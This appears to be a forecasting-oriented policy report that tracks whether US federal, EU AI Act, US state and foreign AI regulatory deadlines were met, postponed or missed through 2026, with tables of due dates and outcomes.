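The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to issue a statement explaining how consumer protection law applies when a state makes AI companies alter "truthful" outputs. In April its spokesman told Axios that the statement would come out "very soon". On 1 July the commission issued only a proposed statement, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports. That was 68 days after the spokesman's comment and 112 days after the deadline. The FTC (2026) took comments until 31 July, so a final statement would be at least 142 days late.

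A policy statement doesn't need a comment period, but this one is legally risky. In its comments, the digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the commission to withdraw the statement, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment, exceed the commission's authority and fail to override state laws.

The Commerce Department had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. It still hadn't done so in June, about three months after the deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The evaluation has no direct legal force. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that a state law would remain enforceable until the Justice Department sued and a court blocked it, which could take months or years.

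But other parts of the order depend on the evaluation. States on the list could lose federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must also consider a national reporting standard for AI, but its 90 days begin only when Commerce identifies the laws. Commerce's lateness therefore delays the FCC's work by the same amount without making the FCC formally late. A database that recorded only formal deadlines would miss this second delay.

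The third overdue item was a notice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. It had to set conditions for the roughly $21 billion left over from a $42 billion broadband grant program, including which AI laws would make a state ineligible. On 6 March, five days before the deadline, NTIA's head said the agency needed more time to review comments and hear from state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The notice still counts as late rather than postponed, because the president had set the date and NTIA had no power to move it.

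On 30 June the head of NTIA promised lawmakers the guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On 3 September, 176 days after the deadline, NTIA published part of it. It invited states to propose broadband connections for places that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day NTIA said that more guidance on those uses was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting on 30 September, 203 days after the deadline (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

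Overriding state AI laws was one of the administration's main AI priorities, so these misses are hard to blame on a lack of White House interest. Axios called the tasks tough assignments on a tight timeline, because agencies had to devise new policies that could survive in court. Biden's order also gave agencies 90 days for its first large group of tasks, but many of those involved task forces and requests for comments. The FTC's statement and the Commerce evaluation are formally only documents, like OMB's memos, but they take a legal position against particular states. Forecasters should therefore consider both whether a document is a binding rule and how likely it is to provoke a lawsuit.

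### The deadline for "covered" models

Another 2026 deadline, for deciding which AI models the government treats as "covered", at first appears to have been missed as well. It was set by Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models before releasing them more widely.

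Both were due on Saturday 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on Monday 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. The agencies therefore finished the framework on time or at most two days late.

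The framework was unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and remained so on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. But the order didn't require agencies to publish the framework, so its secrecy doesn't make it late. The official's statement also doesn't establish whether the National Security Agency had set the threshold for covered models. Because the testing process is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the agency set it on time.

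A forecasting question about such a deadline should specify whether an official's statement that the document is finished is enough or the document has to be public. The framework was finished by 3 August if an official's statement is enough, but it was more than ten weeks late by mid-October if it had to be public.

### The record by duty

The table lists the main federal AI duties with their dates. It shouldn't be used to calculate a base rate, because it mixes groups of tasks with single documents and because researchers and reporters pay more attention to important or overdue items than to routine ones. Where an agency had not finished, the delay is measured to the last date given and is therefore a minimum.

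| Duty | Due | Actual date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859: OMB memo on regulating AI | 10 August 2019 | 17 November 2020 | Late, about 15 months |
| Order 13859: agencies' plans on regulating AI | May 2021 | 5 of 41 published by November 2022 | Mostly late, at least 17 months |
| AI in Government Act: plan for an AI job category | May 2021 | Not done by November 2022 | Late, at least 17 months |
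| AI in Government Act: OMB guidance | October 2021 | 28 March 2024 | Late, about 29 months |
| Order 13960: lists of AI uses | March 2022 | 22 to 53 percent of agencies by November 2022 | Many late, at least 7 months |
| AI in Government Act: agencies' plans to follow the guidance | April 2022 | Not done by November 2022 | Late, at least 6 months |
| AI in Government Act: AI job category and staffing estimates | July 2022 | Not done by November 2022 | Late, at least 3 months |
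| Order 14110: 21 tasks due within 90 days | 28 January 2024 | 11 verified, 8 in progress, 2 unconfirmed by 8 February 2024 | On time according to the White House; about half verified |
| Order 14110: reporting by frontier developers | 28 January 2024 | Demands to companies by January 2024; rule proposed 11 September 2024 | Rule not final when Trump revoked the order |
| Order 14110: proposed rule for cloud companies | 28 January 2024 | 29 January 2024 | Late by one day; not final at revocation |
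| Order 14110: OMB guidance | 28 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | On time |
| Chip export rule | None | In effect 13 January 2025 | Rescission announced 13 May 2025, before most duties applied |
| Trump's order of January 2025: revised OMB guidance | 24 March 2025 | 3 April 2025 | Late, 10 days |
| Order 14365: Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | On time |
| Order 14365: FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed 1 July 2026 | Late, at least 142 days for a final version |
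| Order 14365: Commerce evaluation of state laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by June 2026 | Late, about 3 months or more |
| Order 14365: broadband funding notice | 11 March 2026 | Part published 3 September 2026; rest missing on 30 September | Late, at least 203 days |
| Order 14409: framework for covered models | 1 August 2026 | Final by 3 August 2026, unpublished | On time or up to 2 days late |
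| Order 14409: threshold for covered models | 1 August 2026 | Unknown | Not verifiable |

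## Which dates in the EU AI Act held, and which slipped?

The duties that the EU AI Act places on companies have begun on the dates in the law, except those that the Digital Omnibus moved. But of seven main tasks meant to support those duties, all originally due by August 2026, six were late and lawmakers postponed the seventh. The harmonised standards for high-risk AI were so late that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties as well.

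### The score by type of date

A duty written into the Act takes effect on its set date unless lawmakers postpone or cancel it. The supporting tasks can run late because they depend on the Commission, the member states or the standards bodies finishing their work.

| Item | Original date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties in the law** | | | |
| Eight banned practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Applied | On time |
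| General-purpose models; penalties | 2 August 2025 | Applied | On time |
| Most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 | Applied | On time |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Applied to new systems; older ones had until 2 December 2026 | Partly postponed, 4 months |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | Postponed, 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | Postponed, 12 months |
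| **Supporting work** | | | |
| Harmonised standards | April 2025 | One in force by October 2026 | Late, at least 17 months for the rest |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | Late, 69 days |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Not all in place in November 2025 | Late in some states, at least 3 months |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Draft on 26 September 2025 | Late, at least 55 days |
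| Guidance on high-risk classification | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | Late, at least 106 days |
| Template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | Replaced by guidance due 2 September 2027 | Late, then replaced |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 August 2027 | Postponed, 12 months |

The Digital Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban began on 2 December 2026, as scheduled.

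A duty can start on time and later be weakened. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Almost 18 months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support staff's AI literacy. A dataset that recorded only start dates would count the original duty as a complete success.

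The first eight bans applied six months before the Act's penalty provisions, and some countries still had no authority in place when those provisions began to apply.

### Codes, guidance and national authorities

The code of practice tells providers of general-purpose models how they can meet their duties. It was due three months before those duties began, but the Commission published it ten weeks late, only 23 days before they began. That delay is short by the standards of US rulemaking, but it took away three-quarters of the time companies were meant to have to prepare. A forecaster can judge how much a delay matters by comparing it with the planned time between the supporting document's due date and the start of the duty.

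The guidance on high-risk classification was harder to write because it determines which companies the strictest rules cover. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, warned of a possible delay and said the guidance had to provide legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Andrews reported in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the Commission missed the deadline, and CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reported that it then delayed publication again. The guidance counts as late rather than postponed because the Act set the deadline.

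The Commission published a draft and opened a public consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Act required the guidance itself by February, though some accounts describe that as the deadline for the draft. The 106 days in the table are therefore a minimum.

The template for monitoring plans was due the same day and was 175 days overdue when the Digital Omnibus replaced it with voluntary guidance. A researcher who read only the amended Act would see a September 2027 deadline but not that the Commission had missed an earlier one.

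By 2 August 2025, member states had to appoint the authorities that enforce most of the Act. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli argues that delays in appointing them mattered more than the missing standards, because companies can show compliance without standards, but the Act legally requires an enforcement structure in each country. The sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision, depend on the same authorities. Lawmakers gave member states another year to set up the sandboxes.

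### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The Act did not become law until mid-2024, so for the first year the experts worked from a proposal that lawmakers were still changing.

By September 2024 the two standards bodies had told the Commission of "significant delays", according to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025). Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that they said in April 2025 the work would probably run into 2026. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later.

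The second deadline was therefore almost useless as a forecast. The standards bodies gave it as August 2026 in slides for the member states, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), but the Commission set it for August 2025 in its decision, which is the text that counts. The first standard would have met the later date.

The slides attribute the delay to the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, also cites limited resources, a tight timetable and requirements that no existing international work covered. Because of that gap, the drafters could not save time by adopting existing international standards, which the Commission allowed only if they were compatible with the Act. In a later post, Smith describes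 heated disputes over working methods and participation rules.

These explanations all come from people involved in the work, who have a reason to stress its difficulty. But the timetable was short, as timetables for US rules often are. A European standard commonly takes about three years, and the Commission allowed 23 months. CEN and CENELEC approved the first of the requested standards in June 2026, 37 months after the original request.

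In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let them publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it won enough support in its public consultation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to adapt to a revised standard soon after adopting the first.

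The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems compliant. It has several possible completion dates. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and announced its publication on 30 July in their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

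The original deadline applied to CEN and CENELEC's own work, so EN 18286 was about 14 months late. Companies had to wait until October for the presumption of compliance, about 17 months after the original deadline.

EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. Standards for the other nine were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the standard on risk management, which is central to the high-risk rules, reached public consultation only in May. EN 18286 took about a year to get from that stage to the Official Journal. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it before the work is finished.

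As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

### From missing standards to the Digital Omnibus

The original timetable left 15 months between the deadline for the standards and the start of the high-risk duties in August 2026. Companies needed that time to adapt their systems. The Commission also needed some of it because, according to its *General FAQ*, it reviews each standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

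By September 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even if they delivered at the start of the third quarter, the Commission could hardly finish its review by 2 August, when the duties were originally due to start. Seventy-three days after that date, the Commission cited EN 18286.

For some companies, missing standards also meant a more demanding assessment. A provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, can assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, and member states were also late in setting up the framework for approving assessors. Manufacturers of some regulated products face a similar condition.

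The decision to postpone came late. On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that a draft of the Commission's simplification package did not change the dates of the AI rules. Nine days later, the Commission proposed postponing them. A forecaster who relied on the draft would have been wrong, whereas the standards bodies' timetable already showed that the August 2026 date was at risk.

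The Commission first proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that enough support, such as standards, was available. For stand-alone systems, they would have started six months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in products, they would have started twelve months after it, and no later than 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made those two latest dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will now start even if the standards are not ready.

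The postponement nearly came too late. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about the rules for regulated products.

Secondary accounts give different dates for the law's passage. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May, but the Official Journal text records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission's proposal and six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

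If the talks had lasted another week, the duties would have applied briefly and lawmakers would have had to suspend them. A date in EU law can look secure until its last days and still change if an amendment is already in progress. Forecasters can learn more from the amendment's progress through Parliament and the Council than from how close the deadline is.

### Was the delay justified?

The case for the delay is that companies could not reasonably comply on time. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) writes that missing guidance and standards made August 2026 unrealistic for many businesses. Companies have to audit their existing AI systems, set up risk management, write technical documentation and in some cases pass an outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council gave similar reasons in the law's preamble and added that starting on time could significantly raise costs and lead to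 uneven application across the EU.

Standards are voluntary, so a company can comply with the Act without them by using other evidence to show that it meets the requirements. For a company that sells hiring software and can assess its own product, the missing standards meant more legal uncertainty and probably higher costs. The argument that companies cannot comply without standards is stronger for those that would have needed an outside assessor when few or none were available.

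Critics object that the delay rewards the institutions that caused it. The Commission was late with its guidance, member states were late in designating their authorities, and both then helped move the date. The delay did not benefit companies that had prepared for August 2026, and it left people affected by high-risk AI without protection for another 16 months. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several European organisations argue that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law.

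The loss of protection may last much longer than 16 months. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus keeps this exemption and clarifies that it covers new units of an existing model. A hiring system first sold in early 2027, which would have had to comply under the original dates, can now stay on the market indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

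Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for the opposite reason, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk AI. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time. Jean Monnet Saar, a European law site, objects to making piecemeal technical changes to a law that was not yet fully in force and that even specialists struggle to interpret.

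By November 2025 a delay was hard to avoid, because no decision in Brussels could have produced finished standards by August 2026. The critics have a stronger case about the earlier period. If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards. The Commission could have started on these in 2025, but it still had not produced them when lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus.

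The extra time will also help only if someone uses it to finish the supporting work. Keeping the original 15-month gap before December 2027 required the standards to be ready by September 2026, but CEN and CENELEC had published only one by then.

### Late national laws across the EU

Before the AI Act, member states were often late in carrying out EU law. A directive, unlike a regulation, takes effect mainly through national laws, which each country must pass by a set date. Within about two months of that date, the Commission usually opens legal cases against countries that have not reported full compliance. The table gives the numbers for five major directives.

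| Directive | Deadline | Countries facing a case, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms code | December 2020 | 24 |
| Copyright | June 2021 | 23 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | December 2021 | 24 |
| Corporate sustainability reporting | July 2024 | 17 |
| Cybersecurity (NIS2) | October 2024 | 23 |

Countries missed 111 of these 135 deadlines, or 82 percent, well above the 54 percent Atherley found for US agencies' direct mandates. These five directives are large and prominent, though, and countries probably miss fewer deadlines for smaller ones. The delays can also be long. Almost seven months after the NIS2 deadline, 19 of the 23 countries had still not reported full compliance.

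For a new AI duty that requires national action, the 82 percent figure is somewhat too high, but it is a better guide than the Commission's Single Market Scoreboard. In recent years, the Scoreboard's share of directives that countries failed to write into national law on time has been around 1 percent. That share is based on about a thousand directives. Most are many years old, and countries finished nearly all of those long ago, so a country could miss every new deadline by a year and still score well.

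The part of the AI Act that covers appointing authorities and setting penalties was late in much the same way as a directive, because it also requires member states to act.

### How often does the EU postpone a law twice?

There seems to be no official count of postponed EU laws. The table lists nine well-known cases in which lawmakers or the Commission moved a start date. Where a law has several start dates, the table shows those for one group of companies or products.

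| Law | First date | Second date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II, on insurers' capital | November 2012 | January 2014 | Moved to January 2016 |
| MiFID II, on financial markets | January 2017 | January 2018 | Held |
| Medical devices, general start | May 2020 | May 2021 | Held |
| VAT on online sales | January 2021 | July 2021 | Held |
| Diagnostic tests, many existing higher-risk products | May 2022 | May 2026 | Moved to December 2028 |
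| Cybersecurity of radio equipment | August 2024 | August 2025 | Held |
| Deforestation, larger companies | December 2024 | December 2025 | Moved to December 2026 |
| Banks' capital for market risk | January 2025 | January 2026 | Moved to January 2027 |
| Corporate due diligence, largest companies | July 2027 | July 2028 | Moved to July 2029 |

The first postponement was usually about a year, so the AI Act's postponements of 12 and 16 months are typical. Lawmakers or the Commission postponed five of the nine laws (56 percent) again. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 86 percent. The list probably includes too many repeat postponements, because they attract more attention than laws that start on their second date. For a law that has been postponed once, including the AI Act's high-risk rules, a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of another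 postponement is between one-third and one-half.

The result also depends on what counts as a second postponement. The general start date of the medical devices law held in May 2021. But in 2023 lawmakers extended the deadline for makers of older devices to switch to the new rules from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028. Counting that extension would raise the rate to six in nine.

The reason for the first postponement may help to predict a second. Lawmakers postponed the medical devices and VAT laws because of the pandemic, and MiFID II because regulators and firms needed time to build computer systems. These problems were temporary, and the new dates held. The deforestation and due diligence laws faced strong opposition to their content as well as practical problems, and lawmakers used the extra time to weaken them. Nine cases are too few to establish this pattern, and the high-risk AI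 rules face both temporary problems and opposition to their content.

The closest precedent is the law on the cybersecurity of radio equipment, such as phones and smart watches. The Commission postponed it by a year because the European standards were late. The Commission cited the standards, with some restrictions, about six months before the new date, and the law took effect on that date.

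## How have AI deadlines fared in US states, cities and other countries?

Most AI laws in US states and in Asia have taken effect on the date in their text, as did most duties in the EU AI Act. Of ten measures with dates between 2022 and 2026, seven started on time, lawmakers postponed two, and the tenth, a set of agency rules, was finished more than three years late. But a law can start on time and go unenforced for months, as happened in New York City and South Korea. Colorado's AI Act has been delayed in more ways than any of the others. Lawmakers postponed it and then replaced it with a weaker law, and a court order still blocks enforcement.

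### Colorado: two postponements and a court order

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, with a start date of 1 February 2026. It was the first broad state law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. Lawmakers failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, and instead moved the start to 30 June 2026. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about the cost to businesses and to state and local governments. The five-month delay gave lawmakers another regular session to amend the law.

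On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act on free speech and other constitutional grounds. The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the department's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order.

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office enforces the Act, joined xAI in asking the court for a pause instead of fighting for the June date, because the legislature was about to change the law again. According to their motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, Weiser did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the Act or any replacement until the rules were complete.

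A magistrate judge granted the pause on 27 April without deciding whether the Act was constitutional. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) protects companies from investigation or penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to make that request. The order also covers any law passed in the same session to replace the Act.

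Polis signed such a law 17 days later. It replaces the rules on "high-risk" AI with narrower transparency and record-keeping duties and some consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new duties start on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date.

A researcher could record this as an eleven-month postponement, or as a cancellation followed by a new law. The original duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination is gone, which supports calling it a cancellation. But the new law covers many of the same decisions and is in the same part of the state code, and EPIC describes it as both a partial repeal and a further delay.

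The text of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), allows a third interpretation. It repeals the old Act only from 1 January 2027, so the old duties seem to have been law from 30 June 2026. Someone compiling dates from the statutes alone could therefore conclude that the Colorado AI Act began on its revised date. In practice this made little difference, because the court order already prevented enforcement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old Act "never implemented".

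### Where Colorado's rules stood in December 2026

The new law also requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must tell people after an unfavorable automated decision, and on how those people can correct their data or ask for human review. Companies' duties begin the same day, so rules adopted on the deadline would leave them no time to adapt. The attorney general had 232 days from the signing to finish, and the legislature gave his office $46,190 for the work, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position.

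Weiser's office filed draft rules on 11 August. The office promised a revised draft by 23 September and set a hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revised draft was dated 6 October, 13 days late. The hearing left 67 days to consider comments and adopt the final rules. Weiser had apparently not adopted them by early December.

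Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date their duties take effect. Attorney General Weiser kept the January date but said that his office would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw objects that this statement is not binding. Weiser's term also ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the law.

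The court order gives companies firmer protection. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December and xAI files its request on the last permitted day, 28 January, the state could not punish any violation before 12 February, even if the judge ruled the day xAI filed. The ruling would probably take weeks or months longer. After that, a company would usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the state could sue, provided the attorney general thought it could be corrected.

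If the attorney general adopts the rules late, the ban on enforcement can last longer, because xAI's 28 days begin only on adoption. The duties would still start on 1 January. A forecaster estimating when the law will first cost a company money should therefore watch the rules and the lawsuit more closely than the start date.

### Minnesota defended its date

xAI had less success in Minnesota, which passed a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. The ban was due to start on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. The judge refused on 31 July because the company had waited almost three months after the law was signed, and the ban took effect the next day. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page in a tracker of lawsuits over AI laws, records that the judge also denied a preliminary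 injunction on 4 September. He cited the company's delay again and found no irreparable harm. xAI appealed.

In Colorado, xAI sued 82 days before the start date, which gave the court more time. But it probably mattered more that Colorado's attorney general agreed to a pause while lawmakers rewrote the Act, whereas Minnesota opposed one. A lawsuit alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a state AI law to start late. A late start is much more likely if the state is already reconsidering the law.

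Connecticut's new AI law began imposing duties on 1 October 2026, apparently on schedule (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). For example, employers that give official notice of a mass layoff must disclose whether AI played a part in it.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's delay concerns rules required by the California Privacy Rights Act, which voters approved in November 2020. The Act created the California Privacy Protection Agency and gave it until 1 July 2022 to finish a long list of rules, including a set giving people rights to information about automated decisions and to opt out of them. Enforcement of the Act was to begin a year later, on 1 July 2023.

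The agency had to hire its staff and write the rules at the same time. It completed a first batch on 29 March 2023, 271 days late, but left out automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day, asking the court to delay enforcement so that businesses would still have a full year to prepare. Most plaintiffs in suits over late rules want the agency to move faster.

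The Chamber won at first. On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to start, a Sacramento judge barred the agency from enforcing any new rule until a year after it became final, which meant 29 March 2024 for the first batch. An appeals court reversed the decision on 9 February 2024. The Act set dates for the rules and for enforcement, but it did not guarantee businesses a year between the two if the agency was late. The suit had delayed enforcement of the first batch by about seven months.

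The rules on automated decisions took much longer. The agency formally proposed them in November 2024, more than 28 months after its deadline for finishing them. Its board adopted them in July 2025, and the state office that checks new regulations approved them that September, almost 39 months late. Nearly three-quarters of the delay came before the formal comment period opened, so public comments on the proposal and the state's legal review can't account for most of it.

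Companies must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, more than 15 months after the rules were approved. The agency gave businesses more time to prepare than the Chamber had sought in court. It also narrowed the rules after business groups and the governor objected to earlier drafts. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules now cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, while Colorado's law also covers tools that assist a decision.

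The compliance date is 42 months after the Act's enforcement was meant to begin. A forecast of when companies must change their behavior should include time for them to prepare, because agencies that finish their rules late may still feel obliged to grant it.

### Three California laws with the same start date

California lawmakers gave three AI laws a start date of 1 January 2026 and later delayed one of them. The California AI Transparency Act requires companies with widely used generative AI systems to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio they produce, and to offer a free tool for detecting that content. In October 2025, less than three months before the act was due to start, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill delaying it to 2 August 2026, which was then also the start date for the EU's similar duty to mark AI-generated content.

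The other two laws took effect on schedule. The first requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged it in court in the last days of December 2025, but this did not delay it. The second, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

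Legislators had little time to postpone Senate Bill 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the legislature did not meet again until January. The AI Transparency Act and the Colorado AI Act each had more than 15 months between signature and original start date, which gave opponents a full legislative session to ask for changes. The law on training data had about as long and still took effect on schedule, so a long wait makes a postponement possible but not certain. For a new state law, a forecaster can check whether the legislature will meet before the start date and whether anyone has introduced a bill to change that date.

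### New York City and South Korea delayed enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect on its original date, 1 January 2023, but the city did not enforce it until 5 July. The law requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias, and to tell candidates about the tools.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed detailed rules for Local Law 144 in September 2022 and received many comments, including questions about which tools the law covered. In December it published a second proposal and announced that it would not enforce the law until 15 April 2023. It issued the final rules in April and delayed enforcement by another 81 days. This is one of the clearer cases of public comments causing a delay.

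The city council did not change the law during those 185 days, so a count of effective dates would miss the delay. Even the later enforcement date is a poor guide to how strictly the city applied the law. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in its first two years of enforcement. A law that relies on complaints is hard to enforce if candidates don't know that an algorithm assessed them.

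It is too early to judge whether New York State's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, will take effect on time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the agreed start date is 1 January 2027.

South Korea also left a gap between its law taking effect and fines starting, but announced the gap in advance. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026 as planned. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adjust. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

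The ministry also left companies little time to study the details, because it took comments on the Act's implementing decree until late December 2025, a month before the Act took effect. The grace period therefore made up for late rules without any change to the law. It has no fixed end, since "at least a year" means only that fines can't begin before January 2027. The ministry can delay the fines again more easily than parliament can change the dates in a law.

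### China's labeling rules

China's rules requiring companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video took effect on schedule on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies had issued them in March. A mandatory national standard with the technical details took effect the same day, and companies had about six months beforehand to read both texts.

The Chinese date was easier to keep than most deadlines set for US agencies. The government chose it after finishing the rules, whereas Congress usually sets a deadline before an agency has started writing. The record would be a better test of Chinese officials' punctuality if they had announced a date when they published the draft in September 2024.

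China has been less predictable about laws it has only planned. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. These plans set no binding deadline, so the draft was not strictly late or postponed. Still, someone who used the 2023 plan to predict when China would adopt an AI law would have been wrong.

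### How many dates held?

The table gives the outcome for each measure, and for each delay it shows who caused it.

| Measure | Original date | What happened | Outcome | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Moved to 30 June 2026; narrower law from 1 January 2027 | Postponed, 11 months, and weakened | Legislature; court order on enforcement |
| California: rules on automated decisions | 1 July 2022 | Approved September 2025; compliance from 1 January 2027 | Late, almost 39 months | Agency |
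| California: AI Transparency Act | 1 January 2026 | Moved to 2 August 2026 | Postponed, 7 months | Legislature |
| California: training data | 1 January 2026 | Took effect | On time | – |
| California: frontier models | 1 January 2026 | Took effect | On time | – |
| New York City: hiring algorithms | 1 January 2023 | Took effect; enforcement from 5 July 2023 | On time; enforced 6 months later | Agency |
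| Minnesota: fake nude images | 1 August 2026 | Took effect | On time | – |
| Connecticut: first duties of AI law | 1 October 2026 | Applied | On time | – |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Took effect; no fines for at least a year | On time; fines at least 12 months later | Ministry |
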